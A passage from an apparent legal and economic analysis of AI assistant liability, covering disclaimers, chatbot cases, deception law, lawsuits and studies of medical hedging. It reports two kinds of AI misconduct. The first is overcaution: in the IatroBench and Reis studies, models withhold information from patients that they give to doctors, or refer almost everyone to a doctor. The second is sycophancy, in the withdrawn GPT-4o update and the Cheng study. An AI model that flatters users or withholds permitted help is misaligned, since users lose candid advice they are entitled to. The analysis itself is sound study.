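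If a company could limit its liability only in this way, it would have a reason to find out what its assistant does badly, which it doesn't need to know to disclaim everything. Its assistant could also answer firmly within those limits.

### Where American small print stops

American courts are fairly willing to enforce limits on purely financial losses, so the tenant might well be limited to $100. But under the newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid claim for bodily injury. If courts treat ChatGPT as a product, the limit in its terms should not defeat Scott Winters's product claims over the blood clots in his lungs.

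California judges can also refuse to enforce waivers of negligence claims, and OpenAI and Google both chose California law for their terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to waive his right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. The state's highest court held the waiver invalid because the hospital offered an essential service to the public on standard terms, the patient was in no position to bargain, and he couldn't pay extra to keep his rights. Much of that is also true of AI assistants. But people who use an app don't place themselves under the company's physical control, as hospital patients do. A court could also decide that an assistant is not yet an essential service.

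Even an unenforceable limit can protect a company, because a user who reads "$100" may give up. All three sets of terms apply only as far as the law allows, but a user who has lost a lot of money or been ill for months would need a lawyer to tell her how far that is.

Contract terms also generally bind only the people who agreed to them. Nippon Life never accepted OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI would have trouble applying the $100 limit to the insurer's claim for the cost of responding to filings drafted with ChatGPT. Walters wasn't bound by the terms either, and the warnings helped defeat his claim only because of their effect on Riehl. In most states, minors can cancel contracts that would bind an adult, and OpenAI accepts users as young as 13 with a parent's permission.

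Warnings can still reduce what a company pays for an injury. In California, a jury can lower the damages if the injured person was partly at fault, and OpenAI could argue that this applies to someone who ignored clear advice to see a doctor. That argument is much stronger if the warning was in the answer and addressed the person's own symptoms than if it was a line at the bottom of every screen.

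### Blaming the chatbot

Some businesses have tried to escape responsibility for their chatbot's answers by treating it as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

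The tribunal called this argument remarkable and ruled against the airline. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. AI companies write nearly the opposite in their terms, where they tell users to check every answer. But the tribunal did not reject such terms. Air Canada hinted at a contractual defense but failed to produce the relevant part of its contract with passengers.

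The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeals court, reached a similar result in 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had allegedly told people that the two doctors who ran the company were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which was untrue. A consumer organization sued under Germany's law against misleading commercial practices. The court ordered the company to stop the false claims and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, whatever data it had learned from. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court because the question was new.

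California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI's answer caused the injury, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much the user was to blame.

DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German decisions suggest that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on the companies' own websites. Both cases were easy in one respect, because each business already knew the facts about its own fares or doctors. It could have helped customers by having the chatbot quote the policy page. OpenAI has no such page to quote when the woman asks about her calf. If judges were equally strict about medical answers, the easiest precaution would be to have the chatbot say less.

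### Advertising that contradicts the small print

A company may disclaim accuracy in its terms but promise it in its advertising. Under a 1983 policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their choices. The FTC considers the overall impression, so accurate small print usually can't make up for a misleading headline. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

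Suppose a company advertises its assistant as "a doctor in your pocket" but states in its terms that nobody should rely on it for medical advice. The woman with the sore calf has seen the advertisement and probably hasn't read the terms. The advertisement would probably affect her decision to ask the assistant instead of a nurse. The disclaimer might even hurt the company, since it suggests that the company knew the advertisement was untrue. Nippon Life is already using OpenAI's policy on legal advice against OpenAI in this way.

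The FTC applied these rules to AI advice in its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and the order became final in early 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the limits of its legal features, and it prohibits the company from claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

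DoNotPay could comply with the order by testing and improving its product until the claim was true, or by dropping the claim and leaving the product alone. Dropping the claim is far cheaper. It still helps customers, who can decide how much to trust a service that no longer calls itself a lawyer, but it doesn't improve the service's answers.

State attorneys general have now brought much larger cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely described its product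 as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

The states have yet to prove any of this. OpenAI could reply that "trustworthy" is an opinion, which deception law generally lets sellers express, and that it warned users about errors throughout. The claim that a product is "reliable" is easier to test, especially when people use the product to make decisions about medication or taxes. The warnings might also count against OpenAI if they were much less prominent than the praise. OpenAI's terms give it little protection against the states, because a state enforcing its own law never agreed to a $100 limit or to arbitration.

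Most of the harms that Bernard and Hendrix describe involve things ChatGPT said. The closest to an error of omission is its alleged failure to discourage violence and suicide. An attorney general could use the same laws against a company that advertised its assistant as a source of straight answers and then trained it to be vague about health. That claim would be harder to prove, because the state would need to show what the model could have told people.

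### Can a state law make an assistant deceptive?

The federal government has suggested that state laws may cause AI models to deceive. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FTC to issue a policy statement on AI explaining when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. Trump's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which he said might force models to produce false results.

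The theory could apply to advice. If a state required assistants to tell people with one swollen leg that they probably had a strain, a company couldn't obey without misleading them. Few laws require misleading advice so directly. A rule that an assistant must identify itself as an AI doesn't change the rest of its answer, and neither does New York's amended bill, which would stop operators from using such a notice to avoid liability for impersonation. A law that makes an assistant openly refuse medical questions is bad for candor, but the refusal is hard to call deceptive because the user knows she hasn't had an answer.

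The FTC Act doesn't expressly override state consumer laws, so a company would have to persuade a court that obeying both laws was impossible or that the state law obstructed the federal one. An FTC policy statement can support that argument, but it doesn't bind the court.

### What the rules reward

A fully enforceable disclaimer would reduce hedging but also make answers less accurate, as the lease example shows. Suppose courts always upheld a $100 limit on damages, and only one harmful error in 1,000 led to a payment because few people would bring a claim for so little. The assistant is wrong 5% of the time, so the company's expected liability for a direct answer falls to half a cent. A direct answer earns the company ten cents more than a hedge, so the company lets the assistant answer directly, and the tenant gains $450 on average.

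Now suppose the company switches to a cheaper model that is wrong 10% of the time. A direct answer then costs the tenant $100 on average:

0.90 × $1,000 − 0.10 × $10,000 = $900 − $1,000 = −$100

The company's expected liability rises from half a cent to one cent. It still answers directly and has almost no legal reason to go back to the better model. Competition might give it a reason if users could tell the two models apart.

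Disclaimers are least enforceable for physical injuries, so companies still have a reason to make medical answers accurate, but also a reason to hedge. A rule like the one for surveyors would encourage accuracy more and hedging less, because it protects an adviser who states the limits of the job and then does that job carefully. To benefit from it, a company would have to write disclaimers that fit the question. It would still face some uncertainty, because a judge might later decide that something in the answer should have led the assistant to investigate further.

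Deception law mostly encourages companies to market their assistants modestly. It encourages them to improve the answers only when a claim such as "reliable" would add enough sales to justify the cost of proving it. Even then, whether the answers improve depends largely on what counts as proof. An assistant that hedges on every hard question will make few outright errors, so a company could truthfully advertise it as "rarely wrong". If regulators want such claims to show that people get good advice, they will have to count the warnings an assistant left out as well as its mistakes.

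## Does the law push assistants to agree with their users?

The law seems to do little to make assistants agree with their users. An assistant that agrees repeats the answer its user already had, rather than leaving her without one as a hedging assistant does. If the woman with the sore calf mentions her race on Saturday, "good luck" will please her more than a vague reply would. Models learn to agree mainly from training on people's approval, and companies profit from it. So far the law has mostly failed to discourage it.

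### How a model learns to please

The people whose ratings train an assistant can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but checking whether it is right may take them an hour or require medical training. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed such ratings and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

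The economist Canice Prendergast described a similar problem among employees in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In his model, a manager can't measure a worker's results directly, so she judges his report by comparing it with her own findings. If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best to report what he found, because that is also his best guess at what she found. Once he gets a hint of her opinion, his best guess lies between his evidence and the hint, so he shades his report toward her view. Tying his pay more closely to her judgment makes him work harder, but it also makes him shade more. A firm may therefore do better to weaken the incentive, accepting less effort to get more honest reports.

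People who rate an assistant are in much the same position as Prendergast's manager. They score answers they can't easily check, and their questions often reveal their opinions. The problem is worse with assistants in one respect, because many users enjoy being agreed with and come back for more, while the manager gains nothing from it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI scores answers during training with several reward signals, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes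 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and measuring how much people like a model is a poor way to find out whether it flatters them. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

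OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company's written rules had not prevented the problem. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back models that behave badly, even when users like them.

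OpenAI got less encouragement from its users. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice and other questions, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

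A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models' average endorsement rate was 47%, counting only replies that explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side on about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the wrongdoer in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot built to be sycophantic or not. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got non-sycophantic ones.

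| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or to AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many called the sycophantic models "objective" or "honest". People who were told that AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. A cold, mechanical tone did not change their judgment either.

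These figures describe what people said they felt and intended after one reply or one short chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler instead of flattery making them prouder. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier draft that they chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts for the live chats. Some participants may well have been in the right, in which case the chatbot was correct to agree with them. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of bad judgment, because other people had already agreed who was at fault.

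The models in the study, including GPT-4o, are now old, and developers have since reported progress. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that on prompts likely to provoke flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6% of the time. These figures come from the company that sells the models, and a test of obvious flattery may miss the subtler sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured. Still, they suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy substantially when it tries.

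### Doctors whose patients grade them

Doctors were tempted to please their patients long before chatbots existed. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 online consultations for coughs, colds and similar infections, most of which antibiotics can't cure. About 91% of the patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with about 73% of those who got no prescription. This gave doctors who wanted higher ratings a reason to prescribe antibiotics.

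In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton and colleagues followed a national sample of about 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on care than the least satisfied and were 26% more likely to die during the study. The researchers adjusted for health, but patients who were sicker in ways the survey missed may also have seen more of their doctors and liked them better. The result is a reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure of good care, but it doesn't prove that pleasing patients makes them more likely to die.

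One medical study offers some support for the idea that the law encourages agreement. Stelfox and colleagues (2005) compared patient satisfaction scores with malpractice suits for 353 doctors at an American teaching hospital. The lowest-rated third had about twice the rate of suits of the highest-rated third, so a doctor who fears being sued has a reason to want patients to like them. But patients also like doctors who listen, explain and turn up on time, and a doctor can do all of that while refusing a patient's request for an antibiotic.

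### What the law contributes

Liability could plausibly push assistants to agree with their users. If an assistant talks the runner out of her race and her leg turns out to be fine, the mistake came from the assistant. If it wishes her luck and she collapses, the company can say that she had already decided to run and that its terms told her not to rely on the answer. An adviser worried about blame might therefore prefer not to challenge people's plans.

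That defense can be strong, because someone who was flattered usually had the idea already. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write to the other person in the quarrel. After disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. So of every 100 people who were flattered, 50 didn't apologize, and 25 of those presumably wouldn't have apologized after criticism either. That leaves flattery responsible for half of the 50 cases. The ordinary rule on causation requires more than half, so even this large effect would fall just short. Courts also don't award damages for estrangement from a sibling.

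Most of the evidence suggests that the law fails to deter agreement, and little suggests that the law causes it. If legal caution caused agreement, it should be most common on questions about medicine and law, where companies are most exposed to lawsuits. Yet the models also took the wrong side in Reddit quarrels that were unlikely to reach court, and sometimes approved of forgery, which a cautious company would discourage. Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency in models from American, Chinese and French developers, who face different courts. Seven of the 11 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers often have no direct dealings with the user. OpenAI's account of its failed update discusses reward signals and trials, not legal risk, although a company facing lawsuits would be unlikely to disclose a legal motive.

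Most of the lawsuits are also about chatbots agreeing with users. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT praised him for staying away from the hospital, and Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT told Graciela Dela Torre what she wanted to hear about her lawyer. A lawyer advising OpenAI today could cite far more lawsuits over agreement than over contradiction.

The law may still contribute indirectly by encouraging assistants to hedge. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Suppose a company trains its assistant to avoid firm medical advice, and it tells the runner that many factors matter and the decision is hers. She may well take that as permission to race. If so, any law that makes assistants vaguer also unintentionally makes them more agreeable in effect. The researchers noticed this reaction to neutral replies while designing their experiments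 and didn't measure how strong it is in medical or legal advice.

It takes a lot of legal pressure to deter companies from making their assistants agreeable, because agreeable assistants are profitable. If, hypothetically, a more agreeable assistant kept one extra subscriber in every hundred, and each was worth $240 a year, a company with 10 million subscribers would gain $24 million a year. A few large verdicts over deaths could cost more than that. But the company could avoid most such verdicts by changing how its assistant handles talk of suicide and delusions, while still letting it side with users on everyday matters such as family arguments.

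### The attempt to make sycophancy a defect

The main test of the law is a group of lawsuits before a judge in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that the chatbot became his confidant and therapist, and that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations but didn't.

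Seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the courts to handle them together with *Raine*, and listed "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" and round-the-clock availability among the features that allegedly made ChatGPT dangerous. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered 12, and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it.

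The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI chose to build a product that affirms whatever its user feels, and that this design is dangerous for someone who feels suicidal or believes that others are plotting against him. A general tendency to agree fits the test suggested earlier for a design fault, and it avoids much of the argument over whether ideas can be products. The theory fits less well when a chatbot is accused of introducing a dark idea, which is worse than agreeing with one. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

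OpenAI has several defenses. It calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court accepts that, strict product liability would not apply and the families would have to prove negligence. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by evading its safeguards. The argument about terms is weaker against someone who never accepted them. According to Fortune (2025), the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her.

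The families may also have trouble describing a safer design. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers can't say precisely why a model makes the choices it does. If so, an engineer can't identify the faulty part and propose a replacement. But plaintiffs don't necessarily need to explain a model's inner workings, because they can compare two versions and show that one flatters less. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it showed that it could tell such versions apart and switch between them in about a day.

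The withdrawal helps the Raines less than it seems to, because Adam died two weeks before the update came out, and OpenAI went back to roughly the version he had been using. GPT-5 is a better comparison, though his parents would have to show that OpenAI could have built something similar earlier. California's rules of evidence may help them. Plaintiffs generally can't use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. This gives OpenAI another reason to insist that ChatGPT is a service.

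By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate but related suit over the Connecticut deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He based the ruling on the overlap with the state cases, so it doesn't indicate whether sycophancy is a defect.

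### Attorneys general and legislators

State officials have started to treat flattery as a consumer protection problem. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might break state laws. They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, to let outside auditors publish findings without the company's approval, and to notify people exposed to harmful replies. The letter has no legal force, but its signers can sue. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated people to keep them using ChatGPT.

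Few statutes restrict flattery directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. It requires operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against techniques that encourage people to keep chatting. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that AI had written a reply were no less influenced by it, which suggests that the disclosure will do little to reduce the influence of flattery.

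Washington went further in HB 2225, a 2026 law that takes effect in January 2027. It requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques aimed at minors, such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use. That requirement doesn't cover an adult who asks about her calf. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques for users of any age, but only if they seriously distort a person's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that wishes a user luck in a race probably isn't manipulating her in that sense, even if she has a clot.

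California came closest to a rule about candor with AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025. The bill would have prohibited offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms that included putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. No developer could honestly promise that a model would never do that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using the products.

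### Candor or refusals?

A company that had to pay for its assistant's flattery would look for the cheapest way to stop it. Training the assistant to disagree when the evidence is against the user is hard, so the company might end conversations on sensitive subjects instead. The plaintiffs in one case, the Raines, want an order making ChatGPT refuse questions about methods of self-harm and automatically end conversations about it. Refusing to explain methods is easy to defend, because nobody's health depends on the answer. Ending the conversation is riskier, since a teenager who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may need the assistant to give him a clear reason to call someone.

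Another easy response would be for companies to make their assistants' answers vague, which may be the worst option. If people take neutral replies as approval, a company could remove all praise from its assistant's answers and have a transcript that looks good to a jury, but the runner would still take the answer as approval and race.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and blame users who are in the right. Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test uses only people whom the forum judged to be in the wrong, so a model that told everyone they were wrong would get a perfect score. That is harmless in research meant to measure flattery, but if a regulator adopted the test as a legal standard, companies would have a reason to build assistants that always find fault with the user. A fair version would also include people who were in the right, and count it as an error when the assistant told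 them they were wrong.

Prendergast's model points to a better test. The worker shades his report only when he has a hint of his manager's opinion, so an auditor could vary the hint and keep the facts the same. The runner would describe her flight and swollen calf twice, adding "it's surely a strain" the first time and "I'm terrified it's a clot" the second. A candid assistant would give her the same assessment both times, perhaps in a gentler tone the second time. If the auditor also checked that each reply mentioned the clot and told her to have someone examine the leg today, an assistant couldn't pass by refusing or hedging. Users' opinions sometimes contain real evidence, as when the user is a nurse who has seen many clots, so the test works best with guesses that add no information. A court could use the size of the difference between the two answers as evidence of a design defect, and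 a company could reduce that difference while still letting its assistant answer medical questions.

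## How often do assistants hedge, and is the law the cause?

Hedging is hard to count because a cautious phrase may reflect real uncertainty. Researchers have mostly counted things that are easier to spot. They have found that assistants now rarely say "I am not a doctor" but still tell nearly everyone who asks a medical question to see a doctor.

### The vanishing disclaimer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) looked for disclaimers in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025. They used 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, and 1,500 images: mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They counted as a disclaimer any statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

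In answers to the written questions, the disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The decline is clear, but the yearly figures are based on few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

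Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure looks too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers for about 27% of mammograms, 69% of X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. The simple average of the rates they list for the four 2025 models is about 10%.

The researchers chose not to count advice to consult a doctor, because readers learn nothing from it about the model's own limits. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their results don't show that assistants have become less cautious, since an assistant could drop "I am not a doctor" and still end every answer with "ask your doctor". The researchers also reached the models through developer APIs, so they would have missed any notice displayed in a consumer app.

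Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. But the disclaimers that disappeared were mostly boilerplate, so the woman with the sore calf loses little without one, as long as her assistant mentions that she could have a clot.

### The referral that stayed

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) counted referrals as well as disclaimers in AI answers to 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered every question, for a total of 908 answers.

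About 97% of the answers advised consulting a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Reis graded each answer by its strongest advice, on a scale from no disclaimer, through "see a doctor if it gets worse" and a plain "see a doctor", to "seek help urgently". Claude and Grok gave a plain or urgent referral in 89% of their answers, GPT-4o in 88% and DeepSeek in 74%.

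All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions, as a candid adviser would. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a plain or urgent referral. The models were less discriminating about minor complaints. Questions were rated low-urgency if the person could treat the problem at home or wait, and online advice was enough to begin with. Yet the published counts imply that at least 177 of the 308 answers to these questions (57%) contained a plain or urgent referral. Only 135 answers in total lacked one, and four of those were to high-urgency questions, which leaves at most 131 low-urgency answers without one.

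This is an imperfect sign of routine hedging. GPT-4o did most of the grading, and the doctors who checked its work chose the "if it gets worse" category more often than it did, so the true share of plain referrals is probably lower. Reis also didn't assess whether the advice was accurate. An assistant that explains a rash correctly and firmly, then suggests an appointment, has hardly hedged.

### The same case, described by a patient and by a doctor

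In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether models withhold medical information they could give by presenting the same problem twice, once as a patient and once as a doctor. Six models each answered 60 scenarios ten times, for 3,600 answers, and 44 of the scenarios formed 22 patient-and-doctor pairs. Gringras draws on this study to argue that companies could be liable for omissions.

In one pair, a patient has taken alprazolam (Xanax), a sedative, three times a day for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, his family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and he can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. He has ten days of pills left, knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and asks for a schedule for cutting down.

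Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give him a schedule in all five graded answers. It warned him about stopping suddenly, listed the danger signs and suggested several ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, Claude provided a schedule all five times, each time warning that ten days was unsafe or unsupported by the evidence.

Gringras graded omissions from 0, for an answer that gives the person a workable way forward, to 4, for a complete refusal to engage. He then subtracted the doctor's score from the patient's, so a positive gap means the patient's answer left out more.

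Claude Opus 4.6 graded 785 answers with a detailed checklist and found an average gap of 0.38 across five models. Gemini 3 Flash graded all 3,600 with a simpler scoring guide and found a gap of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36). These averages exclude GPT-5.2, which returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always after using up its output limit.

The graders' scores all showed patients getting less than doctors, but differed on which models were responsible. Claude's grading of its own answers showed a gap of 0.65, while Gemini's grading of the same answers showed a gap of 0.06. Gemini's grading showed the largest gap, 0.83, in Llama 4's answers. But Claude's grading showed that Llama 4 also gave doctors poor answers, so some of its failures probably come from a lack of knowledge.

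The checklist provides better evidence. For each scenario, Gringras listed six to eight things a good answer should do and marked in advance the ones likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for cutting down a sedative. The table shows the share that each model covered, with half credit for partial coverage.

| Model | Sensitive items, patient asks | Sensitive items, doctor asks | Other items, patient asks | Other items, doctor asks |
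|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 90.0% | 75.5% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4% | 90.5% | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3% | 87.1% | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.4% | 54.8% | 34.5% | 36.6% |
| Mistral Large | 79.0% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| All five | 68.9% | 82.0% | 71.2% | 72.9% |

Doctors got 13 percentage points more of the sensitive items but only about 2 points more of the others. This suggests that the models hold back particular kinds of content from patients, since a grader bias toward medical language should have raised both figures. However, the table covers only eight of the 22 pairs, and if each pair counts once, the contrast between sensitive and other items falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Claude also gave doctors 12 points more of the other items, which looks more like a fuller answer for an expert than selective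 withholding.

Gringras, a physician, and a second physician graded 100 answers using Gemini's scoring guide. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Gringras agreed with Gemini at 0.571 and with the second physician at 0.578. The second physician agreed with Gemini at 0.745. These results therefore support Gemini's grading, which found the smaller gap. Claude had graded only seven of the same answers. It gave them an average omission score of 1.43, while the physicians gave them 0.14 and 0.00.

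He blames the scoring guide for the difference. The guide caps the omission score at 1 if an answer offers at least one workable next step, so a refusal that mentions the emergency department counts as almost harmless. His complaint is fair, but an emergency department may really be a workable next step for someone with ten days of pills left, and the lenient score is right in such cases.

A more basic limit on the study as a measure of how often assistants hedge is that its questions were chosen to provoke caution. Gringras wrote every scenario and checklist himself and, apart from six control cases, kept only scenarios that had triggered a cautious response from at least four models in trial runs. Even so, for every model except Llama 4, Claude, as grader, found no withholding, deflection or hedging in 66% to 79% of answers, though it sometimes marked a required item as missing from an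 answer it had cleared.

The patient and doctor versions also differ in wording and in some clinical details, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of being a doctor. The answer the patient gets is not always worse, either. The benchmark's reference answer describes a ten-day schedule for the alprazolam patient as an incomplete emergency measure, and no medical guideline endorses the schedule. A careful human doctor might well refuse to give it to a stranger. Bowen Wan allegedly got a plan for stopping her drug from ChatGPT, although she, unlike this patient, wasn't about to run out.

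### Scoring caution against the evidence

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 medical test, comes closer to the definition of hedging. The company had 262 doctors help write grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and an AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets.

One group of conversations in HealthBench tests how models respond to uncertainty. Doctors sorted these conversations into three types. The model should ask the user for more information if that would settle the question, admit doubt if nothing would, and answer firmly if the answer is clear from the start. A company that trains its models to do well on such a test has a reason to remove both unwarranted caution and unwarranted confidence. But the overall HealthBench score combines hedging with accuracy, completeness and other qualities, so it doesn't measure how often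 a model hedges.

Comparable measurements of legal and financial answers are hard to find. They should be easier to make than medical ones, because some legal questions have definite answers. A researcher could ask about the ten-day eviction notice as a tenant and again as a lawyer. If the assistant told the lawyer that the notice was defective but gave the tenant only the 14-day rule, it would be withholding a conclusion it was able to reach. Without large-scale tests of this kind, most of the evidence about law and money comes from the instructions companies give their models.

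### What the companies ask for

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to give people information on legal, medical and financial matters "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". They should also add a short statement that they are not professionals, a recommendation to consult one, or both. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can turn this rule off, but ChatGPT users can't.

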